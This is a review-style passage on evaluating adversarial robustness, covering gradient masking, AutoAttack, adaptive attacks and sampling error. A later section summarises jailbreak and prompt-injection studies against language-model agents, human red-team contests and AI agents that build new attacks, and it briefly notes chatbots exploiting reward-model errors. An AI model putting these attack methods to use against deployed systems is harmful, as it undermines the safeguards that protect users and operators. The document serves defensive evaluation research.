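The researchers took a classifier of one-sentence film reviews and scaled up its logits. They also tested DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that unintentionally made the model extremely confident. For the recalibrated rows below, they rescaled the logits of a copy of the model so that its confidence better matched its accuracy, ran the attack on the copy, and tried the resulting texts on the original model.

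| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Under PWWS | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.0% | 20.4% | 17.8% |
| Made overconfident | 89.0% | 59.3% | 54.4% |
| Made overconfident, attack run on a recalibrated copy | 89.0% | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 61.1% | 56.5% |
| DDi-AT, attack run on a recalibrated copy | 87.9% | 23.1% | 18.4% |

The overconfident classifier gives every text the same label as the normal one, so its extra 39 points of accuracy under PWWS can't be real. The DDi-AT result is more worrying, because its developers could have published it in good faith. Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model in every robustness test. They also found a smaller improvement that remained after recalibration. Dividing the logits by 200 during training, which pushes the model to spread them further apart, raised accuracy under PWWS from 21.4% to 31.5%.

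### The nine defences of 2018

Gradient masking had already invalidated much of the early work on image defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all described as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's limits on the attacker.

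One of the three causes they found is that some defences include a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, rewrites a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000. A value of 0.69 gets the same code, so a small change like this has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attack uses the real encoding to compute the model's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the attack, but good enough over many steps.

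Other defences make random changes to the image or the network, so the gradient from one run may not be useful in the next. The attack therefore averages the gradient over several runs, as it would for a perturbation that has to survive printing. The remaining defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient too small or too large to use. For these, the attack replaces the chain with an approximation or searches over different variables.

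| Defence | Accuracy under attack in its own paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image first | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The rows use different images and budgets, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The developers of the random-resizing defence had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Adversarial training without thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy. The encoding seemed to add about 33 points to this, but it actually made the model weaker. Its developers had trained the model on examples from an attack that the encoding hampered, so the model never learned to resist a better one.

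Both defences that held up used adversarial training. One kept its 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the other kept 15% at about half that budget. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does.

### Warning signs

An evaluator can often spot a weak attack from its results without knowing how to improve it. The clearest sign is hardness inversion, where a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack, and an attacker with 100 steps can stop after one, so neither should do worse than the weaker attacker. The thermometer paper reported an inversion of this kind, with 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another model.

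More recent defences have had the same problem. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that the SODEF defence did worse against RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, than against a standard white-box test. Random sampling is a simpler way to do this check. If 100,000 random perturbations within the budget include an adversarial example and PGD finds none, something is wrong with PGD's gradients or settings.

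A second sign of a weak attack is that it fails on some images even with an unlimited budget. With no limit, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so the success rate should reach 100%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence that kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same grey square. The defence's developers had cited the fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further. The likely cause was a numerically unstable calculation that took one logarithm on top of another. Similarly, if a much larger budget barely raises the success rate, the attack is probably stuck.

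Extra steps should also strengthen the attack, at least at first, because each step has a chance to raise the loss if the gradient is useful. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) uses this check. If accuracy is the same after 1, 10 and 100 steps, the gradient is probably not useful. Restarts should be checked too, since runs from different points should break at least a few additional images on most models. An accuracy curve that falls steeply and then levels off is a good sign, because the attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples it can. The evaluator should therefore publish results for several numbers of steps.

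If a defence's accuracy drops sharply when the attacks get more steps or restarts, the first test was too short. SODEF's accuracy under attack fell by about nine points when the testers doubled the steps of one attack to 200 and gave the attacks five or ten restarts instead of one. The other defences they tested lost very little.

The evaluator can also plot the loss around an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a defence by changing images along two directions, one towards a known adversarial example and the other random. The plotted surface had many small peaks and valleys, where an attack that follows the local slope soon gets stuck. The defence's developers could have made the same plot before publishing.

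Evaluators can also test the attack on a problem with a known answer. Carlini and colleagues did this for language models, using brute force to find the answers. For images, evaluators can alter a copy of the model so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack misses many of these examples, its failure on the original model can't support a claim of robustness.

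### AutoAttack and what it leaves out

AutoAttack turns several of these lessons into a fixed test. It comes from the same 2020 paper as Auto-PGD, and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it for its rankings. It runs four attacks in order, passing on only the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss, aiming for any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD aimed at several wrong labels in turn, with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits.
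3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that moves towards the nearest estimated boundary, much as DeepFool does, again aimed at several wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The scale-free loss counters the multiplied logits described above. In its simpler, untargeted form, it divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, then negates the result. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Logits of 500, 300 and 100 give the same loss and gradient, so multiplying the logits no longer stops the attack. Auto-PGD guards against a badly chosen step size, and Square Attack can reveal that a model is vulnerable even when its gradients are useless.

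Running all four of AutoAttack's attacks isn't always necessary. *Less is more* found that shorter sequences often gave comparable results with far less computation. Shorter sequences are useful for frequent checks during development, but with fewer types of attack, they may miss weaknesses in an unusual defence.

The larger problem is that AutoAttack isn't tailored to each defence. It has a separate version for models with random behaviour, which averages gradients over repeated runs, but it has no way to approximate a new step that has no gradient. It also doesn't try to evade detectors. Suppose a detector rejects any image scored above 0.5. An ordinary attack may flip the classifier's label but produce an image that scores 0.9, so the defence appears to work. An attacker who knows about the detector can raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's score at the same time.

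Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and restricted only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attack has to be redesigned for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. Test data loses its value if developers keep adjusting the model to the result, and the same can happen with AutoAttack if they keep the variants of a defence that score well on it.

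In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network of units that behave like coupled oscillators, trained without adversarial examples. They tested it with good standard checks, though these can't settle every question about its robustness. Because the oscillators start in random states, they used AutoAttack's version for random models and averaged each gradient over 20 runs. They also ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps and five restarts, tried Square Attack, and tested the network on adversarial examples made for another network.

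These tests cover most of the warning signs, although a failed transfer from a single source model is weak evidence. The claim still needs to be tested with an attack that someone outside the team designs specifically for the oscillators. Both defenses that survived in 2018 relied on adversarial training, and high scores without it have often turned out to be the result of gradient masking.

### How close an attack comes to the best known

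A fixed test also doesn't measure how much it missed. In the 815 AttackBench experiments by Cinà and colleagues, no implementation got the top score of 100%, so even the best attack missed smaller perturbations that others found.

Combining attacks makes the test stronger because they fail on different images. Suppose one attack needs L∞ changes of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 to flip the labels of three images, and another needs 0.04, 0.03 and 0.06. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, each attack alone breaks one image, so robust accuracy is 67%. Taking the smaller change for each image gives 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, so the attacks together break two images and robust accuracy falls to 33%.

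Some of the weak results came from programming errors. Cinà and colleagues found five, including ones that made attacks crash. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, one library's version of DeepFool succeeded on only 84.9% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best attacks succeeded on all of them. Running an attack without a limit therefore tests the software as well as the model.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used AttackBench's scoring to build new test suites from a pool of minimum-norm attacks. They repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the combined result most per query. They chose the combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models for L1, on 12 for L2 and on 10 for L∞.

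These counts make the difference look bigger than it was. For L∞, the scores differed by less than one percentage point on each of the 13 models. The improvement was clearer for L2, where it reached 4.8 points on one ImageNet model. The score covers the whole range of budgets, but AutoAttack tests one at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. A score of 100% means only that a combination equals the best result from their pool, which may miss smaller perturbations.

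Their stronger argument is for reporting more than one budget. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every budget, and one model can be more robust than another at small budgets but less robust at large ones. When Scionis and colleagues changed the L2 budget from its usual value, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking.

The average can also hide very fragile inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255 doesn't show how fragile the remaining 10% of images are, and some might fail at 1/255. The paper proposes audits that search for these images and treat a failure as more severe when a smaller perturbation causes it.

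### Sampling error

Because attacks are slow, evaluators often test only a sample of images. If a model withstands the attack on 60% of 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.55 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far, or about 3 points, in each direction. This margin is nearly 10 points with 100 images and about 1 point with 10,000.

A model that scores 62% on a different sample of 1,000 images may therefore be no better. Testing both models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that on 40 images only the second model withstands the attack, and on 20 only the first does. The difference is still 2 points, but its uncertainty falls to about 1.5 points, so chance is a less likely explanation.

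Small samples also limit claims of perfect protection. If an attack fails on all 80 test cases, its true success rate on similar cases could still be as high as 3.7%. None of these margins accounts for a weak attack, which always makes robust accuracy look higher than it is. Testing more images reduces sampling error, which can push the estimate up or down, but it doesn't correct for a weak attack.

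### Defences for language models

Researchers who moved from image classifiers to language models often dropped these precautions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model ignore its safety training. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. The defences included special prompts, additional training, filters, and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker.

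Most of the original papers reported near-zero attack success rates. They typically tested a fixed list of known attacks, or a general method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computation. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, and a search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, and ran a competition with over 500 human participants. Most defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The researchers checked the successes by hand because automatic judges can make mistakes.

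The prompt-injection tests show that a fixed attack can reveal little. They covered 80 scenarios in which an AI agent does office or travel tasks, and the search could query the agent up to 800 times in each scenario.

| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
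| Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON, a hidden check | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. An evaluator who used only that attack would give a perfect score to any defence for this model, including one that did nothing. Some of the defences reduced the adaptive search's success, but they also made models worse at ordinary tasks. With PIGuard, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

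As a group, people did better than the search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. An evaluator who wants the strongest test should still include skilled people, but these results don't show that a typical person beats the search.

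The results also don't cover defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. The search experiments left these out because planted instructions can't change a plan that has already been made, so the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These defences suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do.

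Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. If a defence's main claim is that it makes attacks harder to carry out, the evaluator should report how the success rate grows with the number of queries.

### AI agents that run the tests

Adaptive testing used to require an expert to study each defence and write new code. AI agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measured how well they could break published defences for image classifiers. Its best agent followed the steps a human tester would take, such as making the defence's code differentiable. It broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in real research code. Untidy code was a bigger obstacle than the attack methods. These results are from March 2025,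 so they probably understate what current agents can do.

A year later, agents were improving the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote a new white-box attack on language models, tested it, and built on the result without human help. Against an open safety model, their methods succeeded on up to 80% of held-out harmful requests, compared with at most 50% for more than 30 existing methods. Other methods, developed by agents on small models with random target strings, also worked on a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. This makes it less likely that the agents had merely exploited quirks of one model.

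*AutoDojo* (2026) tests prompt-injection defences adaptively, using a language model to improve the planted instructions over a small number of queries. The researchers applied it to five defences that had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The success rate rose against four of them but not against Progent. Success also varied widely between tasks, so the average can be low even when a defence does little on a few tasks.

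*Claudini* argues that this kind of automated research should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. Developers who can run an agent overnight have little excuse for relying on a fixed list of old attacks. But an agent's failure to break a defence, like PGD's, does not prove that the defence is robust. The *Claudini* agents could judge an idea only by running a complete attack, which made half-formed ideas harder to explore, and the researchers suspect that a better setup would have found stronger methods. Any report that a defence survived should therefore state which agent tested it, how much computation the agent used, and whether the same agent could break a defence with a known weakness.

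## Testing whether robustness carries over to other attacks

Even the strongest attack tests only the changes the evaluator allowed. A model that withstands every L∞ change of up to 8/255 may still fail when someone bends the image slightly or shifts its colours. This is a particular concern with adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, because it also uses a fixed set of permitted changes.

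### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *y* is the correct label of image *x*, and S is the set of permitted perturbations, such as those with an L∞ size of at most 8/255. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images the attack finds. In practice, the developer runs a short PGD attack on each batch of images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

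It isn't obvious that training on the worst perturbation works, because changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss for smooth functions. PGD only approximates that perturbation. With ten PGD steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

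The formula includes only changes in S, so training may even weaken the model against other changes. For example, two toy classifiers might both score an image 0.5 above the threshold. One has the weights 2, −2, 1 and −1 from the first section, and the other uses only the first pixel, with a weight of 3.

| Weights | Lowest score if every pixel can move by 0.1 | Lowest score if one pixel can move by 0.2 |
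|---|---|---|
| 2, −2, 1, −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Training against small changes to every pixel would favour the second classifier, which is the one that a single larger change can fool.

### The record on CIFAR-10

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench for L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. It is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

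| Year | Robust accuracy of the year's best entry | Its accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The record rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020 but by only 8 in the next four years. No 2022 entry beat the 2021 record. The leaderboard may also lag behind research, since *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no entry newer than 2024. For example, the ranking does not include the 76.6% that Habibi and colleagues report for their oscillator network.

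Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust because it has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. But an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by their lowest known accuracy.

An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard scores 94.78% without an attack and 0% with one, so the top model seems to lose only about one point of accuracy on unattacked inputs. It loses almost six points compared with the best ordinary classifier Bunzel found, which scores 99.5%. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 13 points below the best ordinary model. Some of these gaps come from differences in network design rather than adversarial training.

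More computation is unlikely to close the remaining gap in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images, and they project that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% no matter how large the model and dataset are. They also showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their model, and estimated that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked images. On that estimate, roughly 10 of the model's 26 failures per 100 images are not clear mistakes. The human study was small, but it suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what some CIFAR images show, at least when the attacker computes it on a robust model.

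### The same models under other changes

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained the same type of network in several ways and tested each version against four attacks on CIFAR-10 images. The L∞ attack had a budget of 8/255, and the L2 attack had a budget of 1, twice the usual value. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly, and the colour attack uses Laidlaw and Feizi's recolouring method. The last column gives the share of images that each model classified correctly under all four attacks.

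| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Against L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Against spatial changes | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Against colour changes | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
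| Against the hardest of the four each time | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual training | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Robustness from training against L∞ changes carried over well to colour changes, partly to L2 changes and hardly at all to spatial changes. Training against spatial changes gave no useful protection against pixel changes. These networks are weaker than the current RobustBench leader, so the leader's percentages would differ.

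Larger changes to part of an image can also fool models with L∞ training, as the earlier attack on the background pixels of MNIST digits showed. Defences against conspicuous changes don't necessarily work against faint ones either. *BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) introduced defences against stickers on stop signs that smooth the values inside a network's first layer. One filter cut the success rate of transferred sticker attacks from 90% to 17.5%. But every filter failed against ordinary PGD at 8/255, because the filters rely on the change being confined to one patch.

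### Training with a perceptual distance

The last row of the table comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who tried to cover many attacks with one set of permitted changes. They replaced the norm with LPIPS, a distance computed from the values inside an image-recognition network. LPIPS scales the values at each position in each layer to a length of 1, then corrects for the size of the layer. The distance between two images is the L2 distance between the two resulting lists of values.

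For a layer with one position and two values, suppose the first image gives (3, 4) and the second gives (4, 3). Scaling turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. An image that gives (6, 8) would be at distance 0 from the first, because scaling keeps the pattern of the values but removes their strength.

To check whether LPIPS distance matches human perception, the researchers showed people an original photograph and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, made with seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The share of "different" answers for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with that attack's average LPIPS distance. Some pairs showed the same image twice as a check on guessing, and participants called only 4.1% of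 those different. The correlation is between averages, so LPIPS distance may still be inaccurate for individual images.

Perceptual training uses the same formula as before, with S now containing every image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original. The model averaged 48.5% accuracy on the four attacks, none of which it had trained on. The model trained against L∞ averaged 26% on the three attacks that were new to it. Perceptual training also gave higher accuracy against spatial changes than training directly against them, 64.5% compared with 53.9%.

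Compared with L∞ training, the method that gave broader protection lowered accuracy by 15 points without an attack and by 20 points under L∞ attack. A second version, which measured distance with the network being trained, kept 82.4% accuracy without an attack and 21.9% under all four attacks. Training on all four attacks directly gave about the same accuracy but took four times as long.

Perceptual training also gave far from complete protection. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack within the LPIPS budget cut the accuracy of the model in the table to 9.8%.

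### Nine attacks at twenty strengths

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) made a broader comparison, testing 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, for 2,880 evaluations. The attacks included L1, L2 and L∞ perturbations, recolouring, two kinds of spatial distortion, two attacks on JPEG-compressed images, and attacks limited by LPIPS. No model had trained on all nine.

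Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues expressed each model's accuracy as a percentage of that of a reference network trained against the same attack at the same strength. If a model gets 30% and the reference gets 60%, the score is 50.

The best average score was 67.76, for a model trained against L1, L2 and L∞ changes with extra data. A model trained only against L2, also with extra data, came close at 65.44. The best worst-case score was 3.30, which corresponds to an accuracy of at most 3.3% because the reference can't exceed 100%. Random guessing among ten labels would get 10%, so all 16 models did worse than guessing against at least one attack in the set.

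This minimum depends partly on how strong the strongest settings are, so an evaluator using the same method should check that people can still label the images at those settings. Spatial distortions were hard for all the models, so the finding doesn't depend on a single unusual attack. No model averaged above 38.48 against elastic distortion, which warps the image as if it were printed on rubber.

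Methods that improve results against one attack did not reliably help against many. Among the networks that Dai and colleagues trained themselves, the two smaller designs generally scored better than the two larger ones. Running perceptual training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same. A higher RobustBench ranking is therefore weak evidence of broader robustness.

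Similar scores across many attacks may mean only that none of the attacks worked properly. Purification methods, for example, clean an image, often with a generative model, before the classifier processes it. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that these methods generalize well to attacks with other norms, whereas adversarially trained models mainly resist the attacks they trained on. But *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites later work in which purification with diffusion models collapsed once attackers correctly computed gradients through the purification step.

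### Misspellings, swapped tokens and inserted sentences

Text attacks vary at least as much as image attacks do. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied three types of model that score text. Retrievers find passages relevant to a search, rerankers order the results, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers. An attack that edits a text succeeds if an irrelevant passage reaches first place or a rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Checking for these outcomes is easier than judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

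The researchers trained versions of each model against different attacks. One set of attacks introduced errors such as misspellings, dropped letters and repeated words. Another swapped tokens using HotFlip's gradient estimate. A third inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted as successful if the score rose at all. The combined training used all three, plus small changes to the embeddings and, for retrievers and rerankers, copies of the search query inserted into irrelevant passages.

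The table gives the average number of edits an attack needed, with failed attacks counted as 512, the maximum. More edits mean a more robust model.

| Model | Training | Edits needed, misspellings | Edits needed, token swaps | Inserted sentences that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 31.2% |
| Retriever | Token swaps | 66.4 | 18.4 | 30.2% |
| Retriever | Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 10.4% |
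| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Token swaps | 202 | 178 | 21.8% |
| Reranker | Combined | 273 | 151 | 0.32% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 2.33% |
| Reward model | Token swaps | 226 | 258 | 2.04% |
| Reward model | Combined | 276 | 272 | 0.03% |

Training on token swaps helped the reranker and the reward model against misspellings, but barely helped the retriever. It made almost no difference against inserted sentences. Training on insertions worked much better against those, cutting the reranker's figure from 21.1% to 0.20%, but it made that model slightly easier to fool with misspellings and swaps.

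Robustness carried over only to a limited extent, even between two ways of choosing replacement words. Training on HotFlip swaps raised the number of edits needed by BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to propose replacements, only from 87.6 to 111 for the reranker and from 48.6 to 76.2 for the reward model.

Combined training gave the broadest protection, although training on a single attack sometimes worked better against that attack. Combined training slightly improved the ordinary performance of the retriever and reranker and slightly reduced that of the reward model. The models were still far from secure. Swaps proposed by a language model eventually fooled the reward model with combined training in 97% of cases, though the attacker could test 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps.

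A chatbot trained with a reward model can learn to exploit errors in the model's scoring. Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models against this kind of exploitation, which none of the training had included. They trained chatbots with both kinds of reward model and used another language model to compare the answers. At one setting, the chatbot trained with the more robust reward model won 46.3% of comparisons and the other won 42.6%, a small but statistically significant benefit.

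### Chat models and prompts written by people

For chat models, researchers want to know whether training against optimized token strings also protects against prompts that people write. Tamber and colleagues review three approaches. Mazeika and colleagues trained chat models on strings from GCG-style attacks, but did not test other ways of proposing tokens. Training on small changes to the embeddings often improved robustness against several families of attack, but somewhat reduced ordinary performance. A third method, MixAT, added paraphrased requests to the embedding changes. The two kinds of training complemented each other, but ordinary performance often fell.

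These findings show that some protection carries over, but not how much of it extends to attacks by a determined person. Human-written prompts are usually fluent, whereas GCG strings are mostly gibberish, so a model could learn to resist the strings without learning to refuse the same request in ordinary language. Similarly, training scoring models on token swaps did little to protect them against inserted sentences, although scoring a text is a different task from answering a request. Nasr and colleagues also used adaptive attacks to break most of the defences they tested, including some that relied on additional training. To claim protection against human-written prompts, an evaluator therefore has to test with such prompts, including ones that the developers did not use in training.

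### What to report

An average over several attacks can hide a serious weakness. In Laidlaw and colleagues' results, the model trained against L2 averages 37% accuracy over the four attacks, and the one trained against the hardest of the four averages 40%. Their lowest accuracies under any single attack are much further apart, at 7.8% and 25.7%. The first model classifies 4.0% of images correctly under all four attacks, and the second classifies 21.4%.

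Which accuracy figure matters most depends on the attacker. If a system's operators know how often each attack occurs, they can use an average weighted by those frequencies. If an attacker picks one method and uses it on every input, the relevant figure is the lowest accuracy under any single attack. If the attacker can try every method on each input, the relevant figure is the share of inputs the model gets right under all of them, which cannot exceed the lowest single-attack accuracy.

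The number of attacks is a poor guide to how varied they are. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 23 types of perturbation, but 12 of them are AutoAttack's four attacks repeated under three norms. A better set includes attacks that change different things. Image attacks can alter pixel values, positions or colours, and text attacks can alter spelling, replace words or add sentences. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) lists other image attacks, including simulated weather and JPEG compression.

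The report should also state which attacks the developers used in training. A model that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on four attacks kept 21.4% accuracy under those attacks, but only 1.1% under their strongest perceptual attack, which it had not trained on. The evaluator also needs to withhold some attacks until the end so that developers can't use them to choose between versions of a model.

For the L∞-trained model in the table, a full result would give its accuracy under the L∞ attack used in training (49.0%) and under the held-out colour (54.5%), L2 (19.2%) and spatial (4.8%) attacks. It would also give the budget for each attack and the accuracy under all four (1.0%).

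## Comparing these attacks with what real attackers do

In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined how far real attackers use the methods researchers study. It found many people getting past filters and detectors, but no sign that any of them had computed a gradient.

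### Searching the incident reports

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk, they reported that they found no evidence in the database of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

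This is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The database contains only what people report, and a spammer who beats a filter has no reason to announce it. The filter's owner may not notice, or may prefer not to publish. A keyword search also misses reports that describe these attacks in other words.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases that people present as real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems. One common problem is that the attack wouldn't get a real attacker what they want. Another is that academics carried it out against a real product without malice, so it's unclear whether anyone else would attempt it.

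Later papers still rely on the 2022 work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites it for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. Because this citation repeats the result of an earlier search, it adds little evidence about attacks in 2025 and 2026.

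### A month of uncertain phishing pages

For more direct evidence, Apruzzese and colleagues studied a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers for tasks such as recognizing logos and finding login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174, which it passed to human analysts. The researchers searched only the pages that imitated the 40 websites phishers copied most.

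Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of the uncertain pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. This took 4,600 screenshots. They discarded the other 4,500 because those pages were simply unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo. They then recorded what the phishers had done to the remaining 100:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
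| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages used more than one trick. Phishers have used blurring, cropping and similar changes for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. None of these changes requires knowledge of the model.

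Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain how the phishers made these pages. An optimizer could in principle also produce a blurred logo, and only the phisher could confirm whether one was used. They ended their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The sample is also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence. As Biggio and colleagues pointed out, a sensible attacker tries to cause a confident error. A page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common, but much weaker evidence that computed attacks are absent.

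### Getting past a whole system

Most attack research tests a single model, but a real attacker usually has to get past several defences. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam, using the example of someone who wants to post a pornographic image with a link. The system has four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It also blocks attackers who send many queries in a short time.
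2. The access layer checks whether the person posting got their account or permissions legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast or contacting people in patterns that ordinary users don't.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, with models such as nudity detectors and hate-speech classifiers.

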